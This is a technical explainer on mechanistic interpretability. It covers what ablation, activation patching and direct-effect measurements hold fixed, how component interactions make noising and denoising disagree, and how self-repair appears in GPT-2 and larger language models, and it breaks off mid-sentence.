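# Holding the rest of the network fixed when interpreting one component

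## What does it mean to hold the rest of a network fixed?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs, and much of it studies one part at a time. A researcher picks a component, which may be a whole layer, a smaller unit such as an attention head or a neuron, or a direction in the space of the network's weights. They change, read or train that component and leave everything else as it was. The result describes the component given the state of the other components at the time, and it can differ if that state changes.

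In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off the attention heads of an English-to-French translation model one at a time. The encoder, which processes the English sentence, has 96 heads. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and removing the first head of the first layer raised the score by 0.03. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and 4 of those raised it. This doesn't establish that the other 88 heads are unimportant, because each was removed while the rest were still in place.

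Michel and colleagues are more careful, calling a head "redundant given the rest of the model" if removing it leaves performance about the same. Each removal left the other 95 heads in place and every weight at its trained value, while all later layers recomputed their outputs. If the effects of the 96 separate removals added up, removing all the heads would raise the BLEU score by about 2.6 points. But when the researchers removed four fifths of the heads together, the score fell to around 30. So a head whose removal does little harm while the other 95 are working may be necessary once most of them are gone.

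### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and once training ends they are the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes each time it runs. Freezing the weights does not freeze the activations, because a component's output still changes with its input.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. Every layer adds something to these vectors. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, while an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. The running sum is the residual stream, and later layers read from it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,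 a survey of the field, write the stream after layer L as

h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

where h_0 is the starting vector for the token and each attention term is itself the sum of the heads in that layer. It would be easy to misread this as a list of independent contributions. Each term is a function of the stream at that point, and the stream already contains the terms before it, so a change to one term generally changes the later ones too.

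After the last layer, the model rescales the stream (using layer normalization or a simpler variant) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which a final step turns into probabilities. If the rescaling factor stays constant, the logits are also a sum of contributions from the layers, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues showed in *The Hydra Effect* (2023).

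Much of this research uses one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. If a prompt first mentions Mary and John going to a store and then ends with "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The usual score is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, the score averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues traced the behavior to a circuit (a subnetwork) of 26 heads. Three of them, the name mover heads, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

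### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that no longer depends on the prompt. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input chosen at random.

The choice of replacement value matters because zero is arbitrary, and later layers may rely on a component's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and instead used means over prompts with the same sentence structure but three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the information that one name occurs twice. But as Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, no input produces the mean activation.

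Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage that replacing a component's output can do. The replacement deletes information about the prompt, and it can also "spoof" the later layers by inserting information that contradicts what the untouched components still carry. Spoofing is a direct consequence of leaving the rest of the network alone. The other components still represent Mary and John while the replaced one represents somebody else, and this mixture may never have occurred in training. Some of the measured loss then comes from the mixture and is little evidence of what the component was contributing.

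Activation patching replaces the random input with a chosen one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the answer.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the stored clean one.

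If the third run gives "Paris" and the second does not, the component matters for the answer. Researchers often express the effect as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. They subtract the corrupted logit difference from the patched one, then divide by the clean logit difference minus the corrupted one. A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean logit difference, and 0 means it had no effect.

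This procedure is called denoising because it puts a clean output into a corrupted run. Noising puts a corrupted output into a clean run. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behavior, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. They warn that the two are not symmetric. The rest of the model runs on the corrupted prompt in denoising and on the clean prompt in noising.

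The discrepancy can be large, as it is for head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name mover heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched this head on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, in which the corrupted prompts had three unrelated names. Noising the head reduced the logit difference by 0.294, which ranked it twelfth among the model's 144 heads. Denoising it restored 2.575, more than for any other head. Both experiments swap the same pair of outputs and differ only in the state of the other components.

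The pair of prompts also holds fixed whatever the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it cannot find a component that marks the answer as a country, even if the model depends on it, because that component's output is the same in both runs.

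### Direct and total effect

In ablation and ordinary patching the later components are free to react. McGrath and colleagues call the result the total effect, borrowing the term from the theory of causal inference. If Y is the logit of interest, Z the component's output, z its original value and z′ the replacement, then

total effect = Y(Z = z′) − Y(Z = z)

The direct effect comes from the same replacement with one more condition, that every other component's output goes back to its original value on that prompt:

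direct effect = Y(Z = z′, all others at their original values) − Y(Z = z)

The direct effect is simple to calculate because the residual stream is a sum. It is the change in the component's own output, rescaled and multiplied by the unembedding matrix. For zero ablation, a single run of the intact model is enough to compute it. But only what a component adds at the final token position can have a direct effect. The IOI circuit includes heads that detect the repeated "John" at the position where it recurs, and what they add there has a direct effect of zero, even though the circuit depends on it.

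*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the gap between the two measures with a head whose direct effect on the correct token is 0.5 logits. Ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, because later components respond by together adding 0.3, a reaction known as self-repair. Both figures are correct, with 0.5 measuring what the head adds directly in the intact model and 0.2 measuring what the model loses without it.

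In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show the same contrast in a real model performing the IOI task. When they ablated the three name mover heads together, the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. When they also froze a selected group of other heads at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell sharply. The weights were the same in both experiments, but the selected heads could respond to the ablation only in the first.

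Even "all others at their original values" doesn't specify whether to freeze the divisor in layer normalization. Removing a head's output often shrinks the residual stream, so layer normalization divides the stream by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda froze all the later heads and MLP layers after an ablation and found that the loss was noticeably smaller when they let the divisor change than when they froze it too. McGrath and colleagues keep the divisor constant in their definition of the direct effect.

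Wang and colleagues hold a different set of components fixed. Their technique, path patching, lets a replaced output affect the network only along chosen routes. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they block routes through other attention heads but leave routes through MLP layers open. Two papers that report a "direct effect" may therefore have held different components fixed.

Selective freezing of this kind is common in more recent work too. For the attribution graphs in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, researchers freeze the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values on one prompt. The interactions between the remaining units are then linear and easy to add up. However, such graphs omit the computation that takes place in attention, as another article in the series explains.

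### What each method holds fixed

The methods so far change one component and leave the others running. Testing a whole circuit instead leaves the circuit running and changes components outside it. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside their 26-head circuit with that head's average output, and the model kept 87% of its original logit difference on the task. The MLP layers ran as usual. The 87% therefore measures how well the circuit works when the other heads are fixed at their averages, rather than at their values for the prompt, and the MLPs are still computing.

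Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes probing as training a separate classifier to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Probing involves no intervention, since the whole network stays frozen and the classifier only reads from it. If the classifier succeeds, this shows that the property can be recovered from those activations, but not that the network uses it.

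Two other families of methods vary some weights and hold the others fixed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) defines a measure of complexity for a single component. With all other weights kept at their trained values, it measures how large a region of the component's weights leaves the model's loss (its error on the data) almost unchanged. Adapters, a training method, divide the weights in a similar way. *LoRA* (2021) freezes all the original weights of a language model and trains small matrices added to each layer, which for GPT-3 can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. In both cases, the activations of components with frozen weights can still change.

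| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | What may react | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | One component's output, to zero, a mean or its value on another input | All weights; the prompt; outputs of earlier components | All later components | What does the model lose without this output, with the rest running on this prompt? |
| Noising | One output in a clean run, to its corrupted value | All weights; earlier outputs at clean values | All later components | Is the clean output necessary while the rest runs on the clean prompt? |
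| Denoising | One output in a corrupted run, to its clean value | All weights; earlier outputs at corrupted values | All later components | Is the clean output sufficient while the rest runs on the corrupted prompt? |
| Direct effect | One output | All weights; all other outputs at their original values; in some versions the normalization divisor | Only the final sum, and the divisor if left free | How much does the component itself add to the logits? |
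| Path patching | One output, along chosen routes only | All weights; heads off those routes, at their original values | Components on the routes and after their end point | By which route does the component affect the answer? |
| Circuit test by mean ablation | Outputs of all heads outside the circuit, to their means | All weights | Heads in the circuit; MLP layers | Can the circuit do the task when the other heads supply only averages? |
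| Probing | Nothing in the network; a separate classifier learns | All weights and activations | Nothing in the network | Can a classifier recover this property from these activations? |
| Per-component complexity | The component's weights, around their trained values | All other weights | Activations from that component onward; the loss | How far can these weights vary before the loss rises? |
| Adapters | Small added matrices, through training | All original weights | Activations from the added matrices onward | Can training these few weights produce the behavior? |

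Li and Janson state the assumption behind ablation, which is that the researcher should construct the ablated model "solely by changing the value of" the component, "holding fixed all other parts" of the model. In their notation, the ablated model then processes the prompt as usual with the new value in place. The activations of later components can therefore change, but how each of the other parts computes stays fixed. McGrath and colleagues use nearly the same words to mean that the other units' outputs stay fixed, describing the direct effect as what would happen "if all other units' values were held constant".

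Li and Janson keep the weights fixed because the purpose of measuring importance is to interpret the model at hand. If a researcher removed a head and then trained the remaining weights a little further, the new score would describe a different network, one trained to work without the head. This is a good reason to leave the weights alone, but the researcher must still choose which activations the other components should have, and that choice can change the score. Head 9 in layer 9 scored 0.294 under noising and 2.575 under denoising in the same model with the same weights.

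## When does a component's effect depend on the other components?

A component's score can depend on the state of the other components. To make this precise, let Y(S) be the model's score on a task, such as the logit difference, with every component in the set S ablated. Then Y(∅) is the intact model's score, and Y({A, B}) is the score with components A and B both ablated.

### Conditional and marginal effects

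The conditional effect of A is what the model loses when a researcher ablates A while the components in S are already ablated:

conditional effect of A given S = Y(S) − Y(S ∪ {A})

The conditional effect is positive if A helps, so its sign is opposite to that of the total effect defined earlier (the new score minus the old one). An ordinary ablation of one component measures the conditional effect with S empty.

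The marginal effect of A is an average of its conditional effects:

marginal effect of A = Σ p(S) × [Y(S) − Y(S ∪ {A})]

The sum runs over the sets S that do not contain A, and the weights p(S) add up to 1. Someone has to choose these weights, and a marginal effect means little without them. The average may also match none of the individual effects that it combines. For example, Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite a medical study in which alcohol appeared to promote infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and prevent it in older adults, so an average over both age groups would be wrong about each.

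With two components, one number captures the dependence. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call it the cross-interaction, and it is the amount by which A's effect grows once B is ablated:

cross-interaction of A and B = [Y({B}) − Y({A, B})] − [Y(∅) − Y({A})]

= Y({A}) + Y({B}) − Y({A, B}) − Y(∅)

The second line is symmetric in A and B, so B's effect grows by the same amount once A is ablated. This amount equals the effect of ablating both minus the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. If it is zero, A has the same effect whether or not B is ablated, and the choice of weights makes no difference.

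"Marginal" and "conditional" have other meanings in neighboring fields. In economics, a member's "marginal contribution" is the effect of adding that member to a given group. In this report's terms, that is a conditional effect because it concerns one stated group.

In feature attribution, which scores a model's inputs, "conditional" and "marginal" refer to two common ways of filling in a missing input. Suppose a model predicts income from age, education and occupation, and a researcher wants its prediction without age. The model still needs a value for age. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) describe both approaches in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. The conditional approach draws an age from people who share the known education and occupation, while the marginal approach draws one from everybody. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the marginal approach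 often produces combinations of values that could never occur in reality.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a random, unrelated prompt, so the replacement is drawn from the component's marginal distribution. This is one source of the spoofing described earlier. The resulting score is still a conditional effect in the sense used here, because the other components are all in one stated condition.

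### Two toy circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between noising and denoising with two imaginary circuits. In one, a component C computes "A or B", and in the other it computes "A and B". Let the output be 1 when C is on and 0 when it is off, and let A and B both be on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

In the OR circuit, noising switches A off while B stays on, so the output remains 1 and the effect is 0. Denoising switches A on while B stays off, which raises the output from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. The AND circuit gives the opposite results. Noising A lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect of 1, while denoising A leaves the output at 0 because B is still off, so the effect is 0.

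*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third case, the ADDER, in which the contributions sum. In the version used in the table, A and B each contribute one half.

| Circuit | Noising A | Denoising A | Interaction term (noising minus denoising) | Cross-interaction of A and B | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 | 1/2 |
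| A and B | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| A/2 + B/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The interaction term and the cross-interaction have opposite signs because they measure the same dependence from opposite starting points. In the OR circuit, A's effect falls from 1 to 0 when B turns on, which gives −1, and rises from 0 to 1 when B is ablated, which gives +1. To interpret a "negative interaction", a reader therefore has to know whether the researcher was restoring components or removing them.

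A search that relies on noising will miss parts of OR circuits, and one that relies on denoising will miss parts of AND circuits. Chen and colleagues propose running both searches and classifying a connection as AND if only noising finds it, as OR if only denoising does, and as additive if both do. The two searches have to be equally strict, or some additive connections will be misclassified as AND or OR.

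Averaging the two scores may seem a fairer solution, and the Shapley value is the best-known average of this kind. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's total gain among the members. Let v(T) be the score with only the components in T working, and let n be the number of components. The Shapley value of A is

φ(A) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(T ∪ {A}) − v(T)]

where the sum runs over all sets T that do not contain A. The weights look complicated but have a simple interpretation. Start with everything off, switch the components on one at a time in random order, and note how much the score rises when A comes on. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders.

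With two components, A is turned on first in half of the orders and second in the other half. In the OR circuit, turning on A raises the output by 1 if A is first and by 0 if it is second. In the AND circuit, it raises the output by 0 if A is first and by 1 if it is second. The average is 1/2 in both circuits, and also in the additive circuit. B has the same value by symmetry, so the two values add up to the total gain of 1. But these values alone are not enough to tell whether the model needs both components, needs either one, or gets half of its output from each.

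The Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the components involved. In the OR circuit, A could produce the whole output alone, so its value is that output minus half of its overlap with the other component. In the AND circuit, A produces nothing alone, so its value is half of what the two components produce together.

A's average effect is the same in the OR and AND circuits only when B is on exactly half the time. If B were on in 90% of the contexts of interest, A's average effect would be 0.1 in the OR circuit and 0.9 in the AND circuit. With two components, reporting A's effect separately for B on and B off avoids the need to average, but the number of possible states doubles with each component added. An exact Shapley value for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would involve about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

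### Why noising and denoising disagree in a transformer

The same gap between noising and denoising appears in transformers, even though their components are not logic gates. Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive it from the structure of the residual stream.

A component M, such as an attention head, adds a vector h to the residual stream. Let r be the sum of everything else in the stream at that point, including the outputs of the other heads in M's layer. The later layers receive r + h. Patching M replaces h but leaves r unchanged, so information can still reach the later layers through r without passing through M.

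Information can bypass any component in a transformer, because layers add to the residual stream and do not overwrite it. If each layer passed on only its own output, patching a whole layer would replace everything the later layers receive. Noising the layer would produce the corrupted answer and denoising it would produce the clean answer, so the two effects would be equal.

Let F be the function that turns the stream at this point into the final score. It includes all the later layers and the choice of score. With h and r for the clean prompt and h′ and r′ for the corrupted one, there are four possible runs:

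| | M's output is clean | M's output is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **The rest is clean** | F(r + h), the clean run | F(r + h′), noising |
| **The rest is corrupted** | F(r′ + h), denoising | F(r′ + h′), the corrupted run |

The decomposition takes three steps.

1. The effect of denoising M is F(r′ + h) − F(r′ + h′), which Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect.
2. The effect of noising M is F(r + h) − F(r + h′).
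3. Subtracting the first effect from the second leaves the interaction term:

interaction = F(r + h) − F(r + h′) − F(r′ + h) + F(r′ + h′)

The noising effect equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. This is exact because it only rearranges four scores. For head 9 in layer 9, the interaction is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, which is negative, as in the OR circuit.

The word "indirect" comes from mediation analysis, which studies how a cause affects an outcome through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the change of prompt and the intermediate variable is M, so the indirect effect covers every way M affects the answer, including what it adds straight to the logits. It is not the opposite of the direct effect defined in the previous section, which concerned the path from M to the logits.

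Changing the whole prompt from corrupted to clean has a total effect with three parts:

total effect of the prompt = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction

The pure direct effect is F(r + h′) − F(r′ + h′), the gain from restoring everything except M. The third part can account for the whole total effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example of a drug that activates a protein and then works with it to fight a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein has any effect on the disease without the other, so both pure effects are zero even though the treatment works, as in the AND circuit.

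The toy circuits are evidence against treating denoising as the true measure of a component's effect and noising as a contaminated one. In the AND circuit, denoising gives A a score of zero even though the output depends completely on A. The pure indirect effect is pure only in the sense that the rest of the model stays corrupted while M changes, which is also a condition the researcher chose.

This difficulty predates research on transformers. Pearl observed in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) that in nonlinear models, a researcher cannot isolate an indirect effect by holding certain variables constant. Researchers have used inconsistent terminology since then. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is what denoising measures, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow a later convention and use the same name for what noising measures.

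Medical statisticians also work with the interaction term, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes it as the same combination of four outcomes. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue that the term can carry important clinical information, though they note that analysts often consider it a nuisance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the same view of interactions in neural networks. They accept that a fully modular description of a component requires explaining the interactions and controlling for them, but they would rather measure an interaction than try to eliminate it. That seems right, at least when the research question is about how the components work together.

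### When the interaction is small or zero

The size of the interaction depends on how far the two prompts move the component and the rest of the stream, and on how curved F is in between. Let δ_M = h − h′ be the change in the component's output and δ_R = r − r′ the change in the rest. If F is smooth, as it is for the usual transformer operations such as softmax and layer normalization, then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_R

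To derive the formula, we can move M's output a fraction s of the way from corrupted to clean, and the rest a fraction t of the way. The four runs are the corners of the resulting square, where s and t are each 0 or 1. The interaction is how much the effect of moving s from 0 to 1 changes when t goes from 0 to 1. A mixed second derivative measures this change at a single point, and integrating it over the square gives the formula. H̄ is the Hessian of F, the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged over the square.

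For example, suppose F(x) = x², h = 2 and r = 3 in the clean run, and both are 0 in the corrupted run. Denoising h gives 2² − 0² = 4, and noising it gives 5² − 3² = 16. The interaction is the difference, 12. The formula gives the same value, because the second derivative of x² is 2 everywhere and 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

The formula also implies that the interaction is at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_R times the greatest curvature in the region. When two prompts are very similar, δ_M and δ_R are both small, and halving both cuts this bound to a quarter. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier study of gender bias, whose prompts differed in a single pronoun, found nearly equal noising and denoising effects for attention heads.

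However, choosing similar prompts also causes patching to miss more components, as in the example of Merkel and Biden.

The interaction is exactly zero if the change of prompt leaves M's output or the rest of the stream unchanged. It is also zero, however large the changes, if the later computation F is additive, meaning that the effect of changing M's output and the effect of changing the rest sum. Every linear F is additive, but so is an F that sums the results of two nonlinear operations, one that depends only on M's output and one that depends only on the rest.

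In transformers compiled with Tracr, a component's effect mostly doesn't depend on the other components. Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, and researchers use these models to test their methods on circuits they already know. Each program variable has its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can appear only where an operation combines the patched variable with something else that the corruption changed, such as when it compares two counts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs, and in 99 of them every interaction was below 0.00001. A method that recovers the right circuit in these models has therefore hardly been tested on interactions.

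Because F includes the score, the interaction also depends on what the researcher measures. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference between two candidate names, and nothing else contributes. The difference is 4 in the intact model, 2 without one head and 0 without both, so the cross-interaction is zero. The probability of the correct name, counting only these two candidates, is 98.2% in the intact model, 88.1% without one head and 50% without both. Removing either head alone lowers the probability by about 10 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 48, so the same two heads have a large interaction on this scale.

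Counting changed answers can make components seem to depend on one another even when their effects simply add. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models given an image that conflicts with their stored knowledge. In one of them, Qwen-VL 7B, 21 attention heads promote the answer from stored knowledge. In 85.5% of the examples where ablating all 21 heads changed the prediction, no single-head ablation changed it. But single ablations still lowered that answer's logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7. Because the prediction changes only when the margin crosses zero, many small, purely additive contributions could produce the same pattern. Testing heads one at a time would therefore miss most of the group's influence on the answer, but the 85.5% figure isn't evidence that the heads compensate for one another.

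### Why separate scores need not add up

Researchers often score components one at a time and then make claims about a group. For a group G, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

Y(∅) − Y(G) = Σ [Y(∅) − Y({A})] + Σ X(T)

The first sum runs over the single components A in the group. The second runs over every subset T of two or more components, and X(T) is that subset's cross-interaction. For a pair, X is the expression given earlier. For three components it is

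X({A, B, C}) = Y(∅) − Y({A}) − Y({B}) − Y({C}) + Y({A, B}) + Y({A, C}) + Y({B, C}) − Y({A, B, C})

The signs alternate so that each X(T) contains only the part of the effect not already counted in smaller subsets of T. When all the terms are added, the scores for partial ablations cancel, leaving only the scores of the intact model and the model without G. The drop in score from ablating a single component is a noising effect, so it can be split further into a pure indirect effect and an interaction with the rest of the model.

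Testing components in pairs may not be enough to reveal how they interact. In an OR circuit with three parts, ablating any one or two of them changes nothing, so the individual effects and pairwise interaction terms are all zero. Ablating all three takes the output from 1 to 0, and the three-way term accounts for the whole drop. A group of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 interaction terms, which is about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit.

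Papers that compare the effect of ablating components together with the effects of ablating them separately use "redundancy" for opposite results. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) found that ablating one GPT-2 head reduced the model's ability to copy repeated text by 1.9%. Ablating 24 related heads reduced it by 13.5%, and ablating all 25 reduced it by 72.9%. Wang describes a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects as the signature of redundancy. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) instead uses the word for a joint effect smaller than the sum. Its main example is the medical model AlphaMed-8B, where ablating selected attention heads and MLP units together had an effect 1.806 below the sum of the two separate effects.

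The toy circuits support Wang's usage for ablations. In the OR circuit, adding either part to an empty circuit contributes 1, and adding both also contributes 1, which is less than the sum of their separate effects. Removing either part from the intact circuit subtracts 0, and removing both subtracts 1, which is more than the sum. A joint effect smaller than the sum therefore suggests redundancy when a researcher adds components. When a researcher removes them, it suggests that one depends on the other, as in the AND circuit.

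*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) studies a small transformer that distinguishes jets that come from top quarks from other jets. Jets are narrow sprays of particles produced by collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Rai and Ganguly set the six most important of the model's 16 attention heads to zero, singly and in pairs, and measured how much the average logit difference fell. The falls from zeroing the first-layer heads L0H1 and L0H2 separately summed to 2.244, but zeroing both together produced a fall of only 0.732.

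Rai and Ganguly attribute this to redundancy, meaning that one head partly compensates when the other is missing. Their numbers do not fit that explanation. Their sums for other pairs imply that ablating L0H1 alone worsens the score by about 1.51 and ablating L0H2 alone by about 0.73. If L0H2 were compensating for L0H1, ablating both should worsen the score more than ablating L0H1 alone, but it worsens it less than half as much. Taken literally, these numbers mean that ablating L0H2 would improve the score by 0.78 if L0H1 were already ablated.

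Ablating both heads also has the same effect as ablating L0H2 alone, to within rounding. In the other three pairs whose heads share a layer, the joint effect likewise matches that of one head. This could be because the code ablated only one head whenever both were in the same layer. Unless a rerun rules this out, the 0.732 is weak evidence of any interaction.

Pairs from different layers do not show this coincidence. Ablating L0H1 together with L1H3, a head in the second layer, had an effect of 2.570, while their separate effects sum to 3.011, giving a cross-interaction of −0.441. Ablating L1H3 has an effect of about 1.50 when L0H1 is intact and about 1.06 when L0H1 is already ablated. Rai and Ganguly call this redundancy too, but their path patching suggests that L1H3 depends on L0H1. Restoring L0H1's output in a corrupted run substantially changed L1H3's output, so L1H3 probably loses part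 of its input when L0H1 is ablated.

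## What happens in a language model when one part is removed?

Removing part of a language model often does less harm than the part's direct effect would suggest, because later components change in ways that partly compensate for the loss. This is called self-repair, although the experiments don't show that the changes serve any purpose. The first known case was found in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

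### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking their IOI circuit for missing parts. They had identified three name mover heads: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head. To find other heads that did the same job, they replaced the outputs of all three with averages in a single run. The logit difference fell by only 5%, which meant that something else in the network could still supply "Mary".

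Wang and colleagues then searched again for heads with a direct effect on the logits, with the name movers still ablated. Several heads that had contributed little in the intact model were now the main contributors. They selected eight of these heads that had no other role in the circuit and whose effect on the logit difference was above 2%, and named them backup name mover heads. They acknowledge that the selection was somewhat arbitrary.

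Only four of these eight heads behave much like name movers in the intact model. Of the others, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one copies mainly "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. Gong and colleagues found that ablating heads one at a time hardly distinguishes these eight from other heads, but that they stand out once the name movers are removed.

Some of the compensation came from heads 10.7 and 11.10, which work against the right answer in the intact model by lowering the logit difference. After the ablation, 11.10 lowered it less and 10.7 began to raise it. The logit difference fell by only 5% because some heads added more to it and others subtracted less.

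McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, measured how much each kind contributed to the repair. They recorded the direct effect of every head after the name movers on the logit difference, before the ablation (x) and after it (y). A head's share of the repair is its y − x divided by the sum of y − x over all these later heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%.

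On ordinary text, when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, head 10.7 attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favor repeating "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more probable. In the IOI task, the name movers promote "Mary", which also appeared earlier, so the head suppresses it. Ablating the name movers leaves much less to suppress. This doesn't fully explain why 10.7 began to raise the logit difference, since a head that merely stopped suppressing "Mary" would contribute almost nothing to it. The head may have started to suppress "John" instead.

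The backup heads attend more to a name once the name movers stop copying it.

Compensation can also preserve an effect that lowers the correct answer's logit. When McDougall and colleagues ablated head 10.7, the word it would have suppressed was still strongly predicted when head 11.10 ran, so head 11.10 suppressed that word more. In such cases, ablating a head underestimates how much it was lowering a logit.

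Even with the backup heads included, the 26-head circuit doesn't capture everything the full model can do after an ablation. Wang and colleagues removed the same sets of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the resulting logit differences. These were close for most sets, but when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets where the two differed by up to 3.09, which is large compared with the intact model's logit difference of 3.56.

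### Whole layers in a larger model

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 had learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. That model has 32 layers and is more than 50 times the size of GPT-2 small.

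They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". For each prompt, they took the model's most probable next token and measured its logit relative to the average logit over the vocabulary. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect, which they measured by resample ablation. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they averaged over 15 replacements.

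McGrath and colleagues found that for most prompts and layers, the layer's direct effect on the logits was larger than the total effect of ablating it. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes what it adds to the logits and may also remove information that later layers need. Except in the late layers, the two measures were only weakly correlated.

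McGrath and colleagues recomputed the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 added substantially more to the leading token's logit, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

The MLP layers after the ablated layer changed in a different way. Many of them lower the leading token's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted it was gone. McGrath and colleagues call the original opposition erasure. To capture both kinds of change in one number, they defined

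compensatory effect = Σ [direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it]

where the sum runs over all the attention and MLP layers that come after the ablated component.

They calculated this for every layer on every prompt. Then, for each attention layer, they fitted a straight line to see how closely the compensation followed the layer's direct effect across prompts. The fit was best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. That percentage measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss the model recovered, which is given by the slope of the line. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The slope was below 1 at every layer past layer 13, so the repair was incomplete on average.

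The relationship was weak in the early layers and the last layers. Ablating early layers does great damage, but they have almost no direct effect on the output for later layers to replace. The last layers have few layers after them that could react.

The source of the compensation also changed with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, later attention layers contributed considerably more. When they ablated layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers that suppressed the leading token less. The name "Hydra effect" therefore doesn't fit this result, the paper's strongest, very well, because hardly any other attention layer compensated for the one removed.

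A toy model in the paper shows why ablation alone cannot distinguish erasure from self-repair. Let a component's output x normally equal the input u, and let a later component add f, so that the final output is x + f. With erasure, the later component always cancels x, so f is −x and the final output is always 0. With self-repair, the later component replaces x only when x is ablated, so f changes from 0 to u and the final output is always u. Ablating x therefore has a total effect of zero in both cases. Measuring the direct effects of later components before and after the ablation can distinguish the two.

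### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on general text. This is a smaller intervention than ablating a whole attention layer, which contains many heads, and general text is a broader sample of what a language model processes than factual prompts are. Their main experiment ran Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on a million tokens from the Pile, its training dataset. They repeated it on other Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-7B.

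They used resample ablation and measured the logit of the token that actually came next. Their measure is

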